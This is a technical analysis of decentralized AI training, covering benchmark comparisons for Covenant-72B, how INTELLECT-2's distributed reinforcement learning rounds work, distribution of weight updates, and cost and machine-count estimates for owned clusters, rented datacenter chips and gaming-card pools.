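| Training compute | 4.8e23 FLOP | 5.5e23 FLOP | 8.4e23 FLOP |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
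| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

On average, Covenant-72B tied with K2 and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained with about 75% more compute. The three models did not all use the same data and methods, so this is not strong evidence that decentralized training wastes very little compute.

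Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". Covenant-72B learned mostly from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text published in 2024, a year after LLaMA-2-70B. It also had a final phase on higher-quality data, about a quarter of which was instructions and answers, and this may have helped on exam-style questions. If better data and methods had doubled how much a model learned per FLOP in the meantime, a learning efficiency of 50% would have cancelled that gain, and the scores would still have been about equal. The comparison therefore shows parity with older training recipes, but it can't distinguish a learning efficiency of 100% from one of 50%.

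Other evidence makes a very large loss unlikely. In small experiments on identical data, Lidin and colleagues' method did better than ordinary AdamW training on the two ARC tests and MMLU. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute, although that model specializes in code. But Covenant-72B's progress began to stall late in the run, and the organizers had to reduce the size of the shared updates to restore it. Such problems may be hard to predict from small experiments.

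A proper test would be to train the same model on the same text in a datacenter, with the best optimizer available. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization could do it in two weeks.

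## Whether reinforcement learning makes a frontier run easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining because most of its work is generating attempts at tasks, which machines can do without exchanging anything with one another. A project that pretrains its own model could perhaps make its largest run two or three times bigger this way, but the gap to frontier scale is several hundred times. Starting from an open model made elsewhere would help much more. Pooled rented clusters benefit most in either case, because few home computers can hold a frontier model.

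### One round, step by step

Prime Intellect made the optimists' case when it launched its 2025 run. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* argues that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning give decentralized training its first chance of reaching state-of-the-art performance. In pretraining, all the replicas have to exchange large updates, but in reinforcement learning only the machines that update the model do, and they can all sit in one place. As Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, the technical report on the run, describe it, a round works like this:

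1. A trusted training cluster publishes the current model. Relay servers pass it on to the scattered nodes, each of which downloads 62 gigabytes.
2. A fixed formula assigns tasks to each node, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. Together the nodes make 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks.
3. Software on the node scores each attempt: 1 for a correct answer or a program that passes all its tests, 0 for anything else. A small penalty applies if the attempt misses a target length.
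4. The node uploads the attempts, the scores and a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations.
5. Validators recompute some of the fingerprints to confirm that the node ran the right model. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the attempt, because a chip can process finished text all at once.
6. The training cluster compares the attempts at each task and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. It makes eight updates and publishes the result.

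Nodes download almost all the traffic and upload very little. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so the whole network uploads roughly 160 megabytes for a full set of 4,096 attempts. This suits home connections, which have slow uploads.

The nodes keep generating attempts with the old model instead of waiting for the new one. In INTELLECT-2, the model they used was normally two rounds out of date. A correct solution is still correct if a slightly older model wrote it, so the training cluster can still learn from it. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using copies up to four rounds old did no visible harm.

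### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

The engineering worked well. Sending out the model took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the first of two main experiments, enough checked attempts arrived 22 minutes after each transfer. The training cluster took about as long to make its updates, so its chips were rarely idle.

The 800 nodes probably had far fewer owners. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 compute contributors by name, two of whom appear to be co-authors.

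Generating attempts reportedly took 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training on them, which is surprisingly high. At 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, a ratio of 4.5 would mean that the nodes generated 13.5 tokens for every one the cluster used. The cluster did discard every task on which all the attempts got the same score, since these teach the model nothing, but to explain the ratio this way, it would have had to discard more than nine tenths of the tokens. The ratio may instead reflect the capacity of the chips, much of which goes unused when they generate text.

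INTELLECT-2 was also small. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, each round of training on 4,096 attempts took about 8e18 FLOP. Two weeks of 22-minute rounds would total 7e21 FLOP, or about 4e22 with generation included at the reported ratio. The larger total is a twelfth of Covenant-72B's compute.

The gains over the starting model, QwQ-32B, were slight.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
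|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

An AIME contest year has only 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks from reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which had also had a lot of it already. Jaghouar and colleagues also suggest that better tasks would have helped, and Cognition had tripled its number of training environments.

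### How much frontier compute goes to reinforcement learning

The argument matters more if reinforcement learning takes a large share of a frontier model's compute, but public figures are scarce. The highest come from the coding tool maker Cursor. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85% of the total compute behind Cursor's Composer 2.5 model went into training that Cursor added to an open base model, Kimi K2.5. That figure may include further pretraining, which Cursor used for the previous version, as well as reinforcement learning. Digital Applied reports that an earlier model, Composer 1.5, took more compute after pretraining than during it. These are specialized coding models, so the share could be much lower for a general one.

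Research on how best to split compute across training stages is inconclusive. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, found that pretraining should always get the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess, found that reinforcement learning's share should keep rising once the pretrained model is good enough.

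Reinforcement learning has produced large gains at the leading laboratories. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI used a single base model, GPT-4o, for its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series. Neither example shows how much compute the gains took. A reasonable guess is that reinforcement learning takes half of a current frontier model's total training compute, but the share could be a fifth or four fifths.

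Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because a model generates text one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from its own memory. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, if reinforcement learning uses half of a model's training FLOP, it takes two thirds of the chip time.

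### Sending out a trillion parameters

QwQ-32B is tiny by frontier standards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. At 310 megabits per second, about the median US home download speed, one copy takes

1e12 × 8 ÷ 310e6 ≈ 25,800 seconds,

or just over 7 hours. If the training cluster published a new model every 22 minutes, the copy would be about 20 rounds old when it arrived, five times as old as any in Prime Intellect's tests.

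Only the first download has to take that long, because later ones can skip the parameters that haven't changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's parameters are the same after an update in the 16-bit format the generating nodes use. Reinforcement learning typically changes a parameter by around 0.000003 per update, and the 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, so it takes about 13 updates in the same direction to change the nodes' copy. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy, in which the small changes add up.

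The cluster can therefore send a patch that lists only the parameters that changed and their new values. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models. The patches averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model, and every node still got an exact copy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, calculate a similar hundredfold reduction for their own version. *AuroraRL* (2026), which also sends only the changes, reports that sending a full 8-billion-parameter model over a decentralized network took more than 100 seconds, far longer than generating the attempts, so patches are worth using even for small models.

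A hundredfold saving would cut the 7-hour download to about 4 minutes. With eight updates per round, as in INTELLECT-2, up to 2% of the parameters might change, and the patch would take 9 minutes. That is fast enough, if the pattern holds for a model more than 100 times larger than those tested. Patching doesn't help people who lend a PC only in the evenings. A machine that was off for 20 hours would have missed about 55 patches, and downloading them could take as long as downloading the whole model again.

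Memory is a harder limit for home computers. Prime Intellect says that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, can generate attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model. At 8 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would need 42 of these cards just to hold its weights, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 117.

Jaghouar and colleagues suggest splitting the model across several consumer machines. This is slower for generating text than for pretraining, because each token has to pass through every slice before the next one can start. If a hop between homes took 14 milliseconds, half the median round trip in the Pluralis run, 42 hops would take 0.6 seconds per token. A 10,000-token attempt would then take more than an hour and a half, or over four rounds. The machines could stay busy by working on many attempts at once, but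 each attempt's delay would still be at the edge of what Prime Intellect found harmless.

None of this is a serious obstacle for a professional site. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold the trillion-parameter model, and a 10-gigabit line could download it in 13 minutes.

Professional sites could share the training side too. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with their method of leaving out invisible changes, in experiments with four training nodes and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models learned as well as with ordinary DiLoCo, and each exchange was more than 17 times smaller. But the nodes could take only four or eight local steps between exchanges, because the attempts came from a shared model that fell further behind with each step. If the method were scaled up to a trillion parameters, each node would have to send about 230 gigabytes per exchange, which would take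 3 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI still considered INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run. Miahi and Belilovsky's 2026 run over the internet was a better test of sending out weights, but its models were less than a quarter the size of INTELLECT-2's. Cursor's work may be a larger example. The subtitle of Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* mentions "distributed infrastructure", although that term can also describe many machines in one building.

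### Tasks that need tools

INTELLECT-2 trained on mathematics problems and short programming exercises, and a node can score answers to these in moments. Frontier developers now train models as agents that edit files, run programs and use other software over many steps. On one coding benchmark, Cognition's SWE-2 averages 98 steps per task at its highest setting.

Each attempt then needs its own secure copy of a working computer environment, since contributors would be letting a model in training run its own programs on their machines. The nodes in INTELLECT-2 already ran code written by the model in a sandbox. Jaghouar and colleagues consider this safe enough for simple exercises but write that tasks with access to a file system would need stronger isolation.

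The organizers would also need a way to check tool outputs, because the fingerprints show that a node ran the right model but not that a tool returned the output the node reported. Validators could repeat the whole task, but that would be expensive and might not give the same result twice. The organizers could instead run the environments on their own servers and leave only the text generation to contributors. Tool outputs are usually small enough to send over the internet, but the organizers would have to pay for the servers.

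Decentralized projects would also have to build or buy reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Prime Intellect hopes that volunteers will contribute environments. That is plausible for open-source software tasks, but it would be harder for work that requires access to a company's systems.

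### How far this raises the ceiling

Suppose scattered nodes can do four fifths of the reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2, and pretraining and model updates remain as hard to decentralize. If reinforcement learning uses a share *r* of total compute, the largest possible run grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8*r*).

| Share of compute in reinforcement learning | Share that scattered nodes can do | Growth in the largest run |
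|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 40% | 1.7 times |
| 85% | 68% | 3.1 times |

Even the last row would reduce a 200-fold gap only to about 65-fold.

A project that skips pretraining by starting from an open model needs its own training nodes for only a fifth of the reinforcement learning work. If those nodes could handle as much compute as Covenant-72B's entire run, the project could do 2.4e24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in total. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP, half of it on reinforcement learning, would have used about 20 times as much for that stage. This gap is still large, but it is a tenth of the original one.

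The result would depend heavily on the open model. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning when the pretraining loss was lower. SWE-2, which was built on a strong open model, came within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one coding benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1, but scored 27% to Fable's 56% on another, Terminal-Bench 4. Cursor has decided not to rely on open models indefinitely and, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which has a cluster equivalent to a million H100s.

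The reinforcement learning stage is not getting cheaper either. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete frontier post-training, the work that follows pretraining, is quickly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, much as pretraining did around 2023. A few well-funded operators with datacenter servers could still pool enough chips for a serious attempt. The realistic use for a volunteer swarm is training models with tens of billions of parameters on tasks that are easy to check.

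## What a useful FLOP costs in a decentralized pool and in a hyperscale cluster

A company that owns a modern hyperscale cluster probably pays about $55 million for 1e26 useful FLOP. A project that rents H100s at 20 separate sites would pay about $370 million at late-2026 prices. An open network that pays the owners of gaming cards would need at least $640 million. If the same owners volunteered, their electricity alone would cost about $330 million. The last two figures are the least certain because they assume a very large learning loss that nobody has measured at that scale.

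### The formula

**cost per useful FLOP = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilization × learning efficiency)**

An H100 peaks at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 3.6e18 FLOP per hour. At 40% utilization and with no learning loss, it delivers 1.44e18 useful FLOP per hour. If it rents for $2.95 an hour, 1e26 useful FLOP cost about $205 million.

The formula includes the cost of the hours a chip spends waiting, so a useful FLOP can be expensive even on a machine with a very low hourly price.

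### Owning the cluster

Epoch AI models a 1-gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, and puts the total cost at $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Its plan for a 10-gigawatt run fits 3.7 million of these chips into about 7.5 gigawatts of equipment, or 490 per megawatt. A chip therefore costs

$8.5 million ÷ 490 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $1.98 per hour.

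Each chip peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, that gives $55 million for 1e26 FLOP.

Hardware prices lead to a similar figure. The broker Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), estimates that a rack costs $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for buildings, power and cooling. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* puts power at $1.3 billion a year for a site with Nvidia's next chips and depreciation at six times that, which implies writing off the whole site over about six years. If the racks last six years and the buildings 15, a rack costs about $730,000 a year, plus $190,000 for power at Foxconn's rate. Epoch AI's model gives $1.25 million per rack a year. Financing, maintenance and staff could plausibly account for the difference of about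 $330,000.

Construction cost estimates range from Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt to Bank of America's $57 billion for AI-focused sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion. The $55 million could therefore be off by 20% to 30% in either direction.

### Renting datacenter chips

Rental prices vary so much that a cost claim means little without a date and a type of seller. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), an H100 cost $1.38 to $1.49 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds in July, and $11.68 to $12.29 on demand at the largest clouds. Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53, compared with $2.74 for actual transactions. The $2.95 used here is from EconoTimes'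 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which covers the week to November 28.

The same article lists the B200 at $9.52. A B200 is 2.25 times as fast as an H100 but cost 3.2 times as much to rent in late November, so the H100 provided more compute per dollar. In April the B200 provided more, with its price at $3.68 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and the H100 at around $2.80. The two publishers may measure prices differently, which could explain part of the jump.

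Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects prices from the filings and presentations of companies that build and rent out clusters. The last two columns below convert these prices using the same 490 chips per megawatt and GB200 speed.

| Contract | Yearly price per megawatt | Per chip-hour | 1e26 FLOP at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years (Microsoft, from IREN) | $9.7 million | $2.26 | $63 million |
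| Three years (IREN's recent contracts) | over $20 million | over $4.66 | over $129 million |
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | about $9.32 | about $259 million |

The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different chips and customers, and CoreWeave does not disclose how it counts megawatts. Even so, Microsoft pays nearly as little as an owner because it committed for five years. A decentralized project that wants chips for a 100-day run would pay the price in the last row, about four times as much, before any losses from slow links or drifting replicas.

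A small project is also a worse credit risk. IREN borrowed at about 7.1% to build for Microsoft and at 9% to build for customers without an investment-grade rating. On its recent contracts, it asked for 45% to 55% of chip costs in advance, compared with about a third from Microsoft.

By Epoch AI's formula, spreading rented H100s over 20 sites lowers learning efficiency to about 56%, which raises the cost from $205 million to $366 million. A project would accept the higher cost only if it couldn't get enough chips in one place or didn't want them all there. It might have had no choice in spring 2026, when SemiAnalysis listed some H100 capacity as sold out.

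### Gaming cards, paid and unpaid

An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, is rated at 575 watts and peaks at about 2e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with the precision training usually needs. The cards in the Pluralis run were idle about half the time, so 400 watts is a reasonable average for the whole PC. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US households pay, the electricity costs 7.2 cents an hour.

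A network that pays contributors has to offer at least what they could earn elsewhere. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed RTX 5090s from 13.8 cents an hour, the cheapest listing on any provider. Such listings can be very misleading, because the same page had an H100 for 15.8 cents. Typical prices can also be much higher than the cheapest listing, so 13.8 cents is a minimum. For one version of the RTX PRO 6000, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* gave a typical price of $1.46, while GPUTable's cheapest listing for that card was 29 cents.

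The last input is learning efficiency. At 20% utilization, a 100-day run of 1e26 useful FLOP would need nearly 2 million RTX 5090s. If the model were split into 127 slices, there would be about 15,000 copies of each, and Epoch AI's formula would give a learning efficiency of 15%. A pool of 10,000 cards would reach 43%, but the run would take 18 years.

| Case | Hourly cost per chip | Peak FLOP/s | Utilization | Learning efficiency | Cost of 1e26 useful FLOP |
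|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a hyperscale cluster (GB200) | $1.98 | 2.5e15 | 40% | 100% | $55 million |
| Developer renting H100s at 20 sites | $2.95 | 1e15 | 40% | 56% | $370 million |
| Open network paying for RTX 5090s | at least $0.138 | 2e14 | 20% | 15% | at least $640 million |
| Volunteers with RTX 5090s | $0.072 (electricity) | 2e14 | 20% | 15% | $330 million |

These costs fall on whoever owns or rents the machines. In a volunteer swarm, the volunteers would pay almost all of the $330 million through their electricity bills, about $170 each over 100 days. That makes volunteers by far the cheapest option for the organizer.

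The owner's $55 million is also an accounting cost. A company that trains on its own cluster gives up the rent it could have charged. HSBC, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, estimates that the largest cloud companies earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year, about twice Epoch AI's figure for the cost of ownership. At that rate, the owner's run costs around $110 million, which is still less than a third of the cost in any other row.

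### Which input decides the ranking

| Input changed | Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning loss | Volunteers | $330 million | $50 million |
| No learning loss | Paid open network | $640 million | $96 million |
| No learning loss | Rented H100s at 20 sites | $370 million | $205 million |
| Gaming cards reach 40% utilization | Paid open network | $640 million | $320 million |
| Gaming cards reach 40% utilization | Volunteers | $330 million | $250 million |
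| H100s rent for $1.45 (cheapest marketplaces) | Rented H100s at 20 sites | $370 million | $180 million |
| H100s rent for $12 (large clouds, on demand) | Rented H100s at 20 sites | $370 million | $1.5 billion |
| Gaming cards rent for three times the minimum | Paid open network | $640 million | $1.9 billion |
| Household power costs 30 cents, as in much of Europe | Volunteers | $330 million | $560 million |
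| Racks last three years instead of six | Owner | $55 million | $80 million |
| Power costs twice as much | Owner | $55 million | $63 million |

(Volunteers gain less than the paid network from higher utilization because a busier card draws more power, here about 600 watts for the whole PC.)

The cost ranking of the three decentralized cases depends on learning efficiency. With no learning loss, both kinds of gaming-card pool cost less than half as much as the rented H100s. A paid network becomes cheaper than the H100s once its learning efficiency rises above about 26%, if it can rent cards at the minimum price. The better optimizers that researchers tested in 2026 might reach that efficiency, but nobody has tried them with thousands of copies of the model.

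Beating the owner's cost is much harder. Even with no learning loss, the volunteers' electricity would cost $50 million, nearly as much as the owner's chips, buildings, power and staff combined. At the base case's 15% learning efficiency, volunteers would need electricity at about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to match the owner's cost.

### The optimists' case

*GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a startup building a network for decentralized training, argues that consumer devices often give more performance per dollar than datacenter cards. This is true of peak speed. The RTX 5090 launched at about $2,000, or 1e11 FLOP/s per dollar. A GB200 chip gives about half that, if it is priced at 1/72 of Bernstein's figure for a rack. The gap is wider on rental markets, where a gaming card costs less than a quarter as much as an H100 per unit of peak speed.

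This advantage disappears at 20% utilization, where the gaming card only ties with the GB200 on useful FLOP per dollar of hardware. If learning efficiency is also 15%, the card falls behind by a factor of seven. Gensyn acknowledges part of the problem, noting that even frontier laboratories struggle to reach 40% utilization and that home devices will have more trouble with failures and slow connections.

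A stronger argument is that the hardware already exists and its owner bought it for something else. Nobody has to recover the $2,000, so only the electricity counts, which is why the volunteers cost about half as much as the paid network. But this applies only while the cards would otherwise be idle. Once people buy cards to earn money from a network, the purchase price counts again.

Datacenter chips can be idle too. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who see signs that some AI startups rented more than they can use. Surplus servers like these would avoid most of the drawbacks of gaming cards, and they would help pooled rented clusters far more than volunteer swarms.

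Long describes three more savings. Scattered machines need no dedicated cooling, which Long puts at about 40% of a datacenter's operating expense. They need fewer permits and no new building. They can also run next to small, cheap sources of energy, such as generators that burn landfill gas.

The saving on cooling is small. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, everything except the computing equipment uses about a quarter of the power, so avoiding all of that overhead would cut the power bill by only a quarter. The gaming cards lose far more through lower efficiency. By the figures above, the owner's run uses about 75 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling, and the volunteers' run uses about 1,850. Even without any learning loss, the volunteers would use about 280. Long concedes that groups of small devices may do less arithmetic per watt, but also points out that an Apple M3 Max laptop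 chip draws about 100 watts and an H100 draws 700. That comparison leaves out speed, and the H100 is dozens of times faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

Cheap power helps volunteers more than owners because electricity is the only cost volunteers bear. For an owner, power is about 15% of the total at Foxconn's rate, so free electricity would lower the total only from $55 million to about $47 million. Power that is available only part of the time could even raise the cost. If a GB200 ran on free electricity but only half the time, its other costs would be spread over half as many hours, and each hour of work would cost about $3.40 instead of $1.98. Stranded power therefore suits old chips, which have little purchase price left to recover.

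Avoiding construction may be worth more than any of this. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US datacenter more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual price for power to open a year earlier. This supports Long's point about permits and explains why the largest companies haven't waited for the cheapest electricity.

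Long argues more broadly that price isn't the central question, because a decentralized network that can gather more computing power than any company will train the best model, and most customers will pay for the best. This argument depends on the size of the pool and on the market being winner-take-all, which the evidence from 2026 doesn't support very well. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that prices for using AI models plunged this year, partly because of cheap open models, while chip rents rose. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model and that the heaviest users are cutting their spending growth fastest. A network that trained a slightly better model at several times the cost might struggle to recover that cost.

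### The sceptics' additions

The table already includes several of the sceptics' points, such as the discounts for long contracts and the higher efficiency of new chips. The hardware gap is likely to persist because a cluster owner who replaces old racks gets much more speed for similar money, while a volunteer swarm gets faster only when its members buy new gaming cards. Foxconn expects a site with Nvidia's Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for current sites.

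Low-precision arithmetic could double the cluster owner's cost advantage. A GB200 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, which would cut the owner's cost to about $28 million if the model learned equally well. The RTX 4090 and 5090 also support 8-bit training arithmetic, so sceptics sometimes overstate this advantage, but older cards such as the RTX 3090 don't support it. A pool that includes both kinds of card has to handle two formats at once or do everything in the slower one.

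Staff costs are harder to estimate because no project has published them. An open network needs people to build and watch systems that a datacenter doesn't need. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues built the Authorizer to admit contributors, and a separate monitor to check the machines in the network against the admission records, look for forged reports and alert staff when a slice ran short of machines. Pluralis had no direct access to contributors' machines, so the machines had to send their performance data to a company server.

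For a small run, this work probably costs more than the computing. Pluralis-8B used about 100 machines for 40 days, or around 100,000 machine-hours, which would cost $50,000 to rent at an assumed average of 50 cents an hour. The technical report has twelve authors, and if each cost $200,000 a year, their pay for those 40 days alone would be about $260,000. At 1e26 FLOP, the computing would cost more than the work. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would add $50 million a year, less than a tenth of the paid network's bill.

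Checking untrusted work costs more as the network grows, because every contributor adds work to check. Repeating every calculation would double the price, so networks check only a sample. They also pay for spare participants. Around three in ten updates to Covenant-72B went unused, so the run needed about 44% more machines than its training compute alone would require. The run's 22% utilization figure does not include this loss.

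### Payment in a network's own currency

Many open networks pay contributors in their own digital currency. Its units are also called tokens, but this report calls them coins to avoid confusion with the pieces of text that models process. The network creates new coins on a fixed schedule and gives a share of them to contributors, so the organizers may never spend dollars on computing. Contributors can sell their coins for dollars to cover electricity and rent.

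Paying contributors in new coins is like paying suppliers in newly issued shares, and someone still bears the cost. When contributors sell their coins, the buyers pay for the machines. If the network issues coins faster than demand grows, the price falls and existing holders bear part of the cost. Contributors who keep their coins are investing in the network, and they bear the loss if the price later drops.

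Paying contributors in coins can make expensive computing look cheap. If a network gives contributors coins worth $10 million for a year's work and charges its customers $1 million for the results, the customers pay a tenth of the cost and may conclude that decentralized computing is ten times as efficient as it is. The low price lasts only as long as people keep buying the coins. If the coin loses half its value, contributors' income halves, and those who rent their servers will be the first to leave.

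The real price of a useful FLOP in a decentralized pool is the number of coins issued to contributors times their market price, divided by the useful FLOP. Where those figures are missing, the rental value of the machines is a fair substitute. Covenant-72B paid its participants in coins through Bittensor. An average of 24.4 participants ran eight B200s each for about 81 days, which comes to at least 380,000 chip-hours. At SemiAnalysis's April price of $3.68 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $1.4 million. A single datacenter at 40% utilization could do the same arithmetic in 148,000 chip-hours, for about $545,000. So either the rewards were worth roughly $1.4 million or the participants worked at a loss, perhaps in the hope that the coins would rise. Either way, the computing cost around two and a half times as much as it would have in one place, before counting any learning loss.

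Like open networks, large AI companies are subsidized, because investors cover their losses. Phillips says the gap between what it costs to provide AI and what customers pay is growing. Customer prices are therefore weak evidence of either side's costs.

### Why companies would link their own sites first

A large company that runs out of room at one site could rent other people's machines or build a second site and connect the two. Epoch AI's study of a 10-gigawatt training run shows why the second option is attractive. Epoch AI found 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the US with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and estimated what it would take to build a datacenter near every one and train a single model across all of them. The plan would need about 51,000 GB200 racks, which could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilization.

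| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Racks | about $150 billion |
| Datacenter buildings | about $90 billion |
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | about $290 million |
| Network switches | about $120 million |

The fibre and switches come to less than 0.2% of the total. Epoch AI also assumes that communication could lengthen the run by up to 5%. The sites can synchronize after every batch, so they avoid the learning loss of replicas that train separately. A company that links its own sites therefore raises its cost per useful FLOP by about 5% at most. Spreading rented H100s over 20 sites with ordinary internet links raises the cost by nearly 80%, and using gaming cards makes it several times higher.

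A company gains quicker access to power by decentralizing. US requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites a study that found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for datacenters that slow their chips for 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay at a single 100-megawatt site costs more than the entire $410 million network.

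Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can find enough power for it. More sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication than the network allows. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* instead takes the same preference as a sign that splitting a run wastes substantial compute. Epoch AI's arithmetic makes that unlikely for private fibre, and the difficulty of permits and engineering is enough to explain the preference. The article also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its datacenters. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for 23 sites. The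 deals may cover many more routes and ordinary cloud traffic, or the estimate may be too low. Even $10 billion would be only about 4% of the plan's $240 billion for buildings and racks.

A company whose own sites are full can rent whole clusters from professional operators, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that they pay about $5.27 and $11.46 per chip-hour, respectively. That is far more than owning the chips would cost, but the company gets a contract, a known supplier and control over who can copy its model. A decentralized pool of strangers' machines offers none of these and, at current efficiencies, would not be cheaper.

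## How much computing power a decentralized project could gather

A project training across 20 sites would need about 52,000 H100s to do 1e26 useful FLOP in 100 days. That is less than 0.2% of the AI computing power running in late 2026, but most of that power already has paying users. A volunteer swarm would need nearly 2 million top gaming cards running at all times, about seven times as many graphics cards as the largest volunteer computing project had at its peak. Cryptocurrency mining attracted many more machines than that by paying their owners, though mining requires much less of each machine than training does.

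### The number of machines

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs

1e26 ÷ 8.64e6 ≈ 1.2e19 useful FLOP/s.

Before any learning loss, an H100 at 40% utilization delivers 4e14 FLOP/s and an RTX 5090 at 20% utilization delivers 4e13. The figures in the table are the requirement divided by these speeds, adjusted for the other losses.

| Machines | Losses counted | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
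| H100s in one datacenter | 40% utilization | 29,000 |
| H100s at 20 sites | 40% utilization, 56% learning efficiency | 52,000 |
| RTX 5090s, always on | 20% utilization | 290,000 |
| RTX 5090s, always on | 20% utilization, 15% learning efficiency | 1.9 million |
| RTX 5090s, on 8 hours a day | the same | 5.8 million |
| RTX 5090s, on 8 hours a day, with 7 hours of catching up | the same | 46 million |

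The last row assumes Pluralis's admission procedure, under which a returning machine's work counts only after it has been back for nearly seven hours. That delay would be impractical for a network of evening volunteers, so the organizers would first need a much faster way to bring returning machines up to date. Even then, they would need three times as many members as machines running at any moment, preferably spread across time zones.

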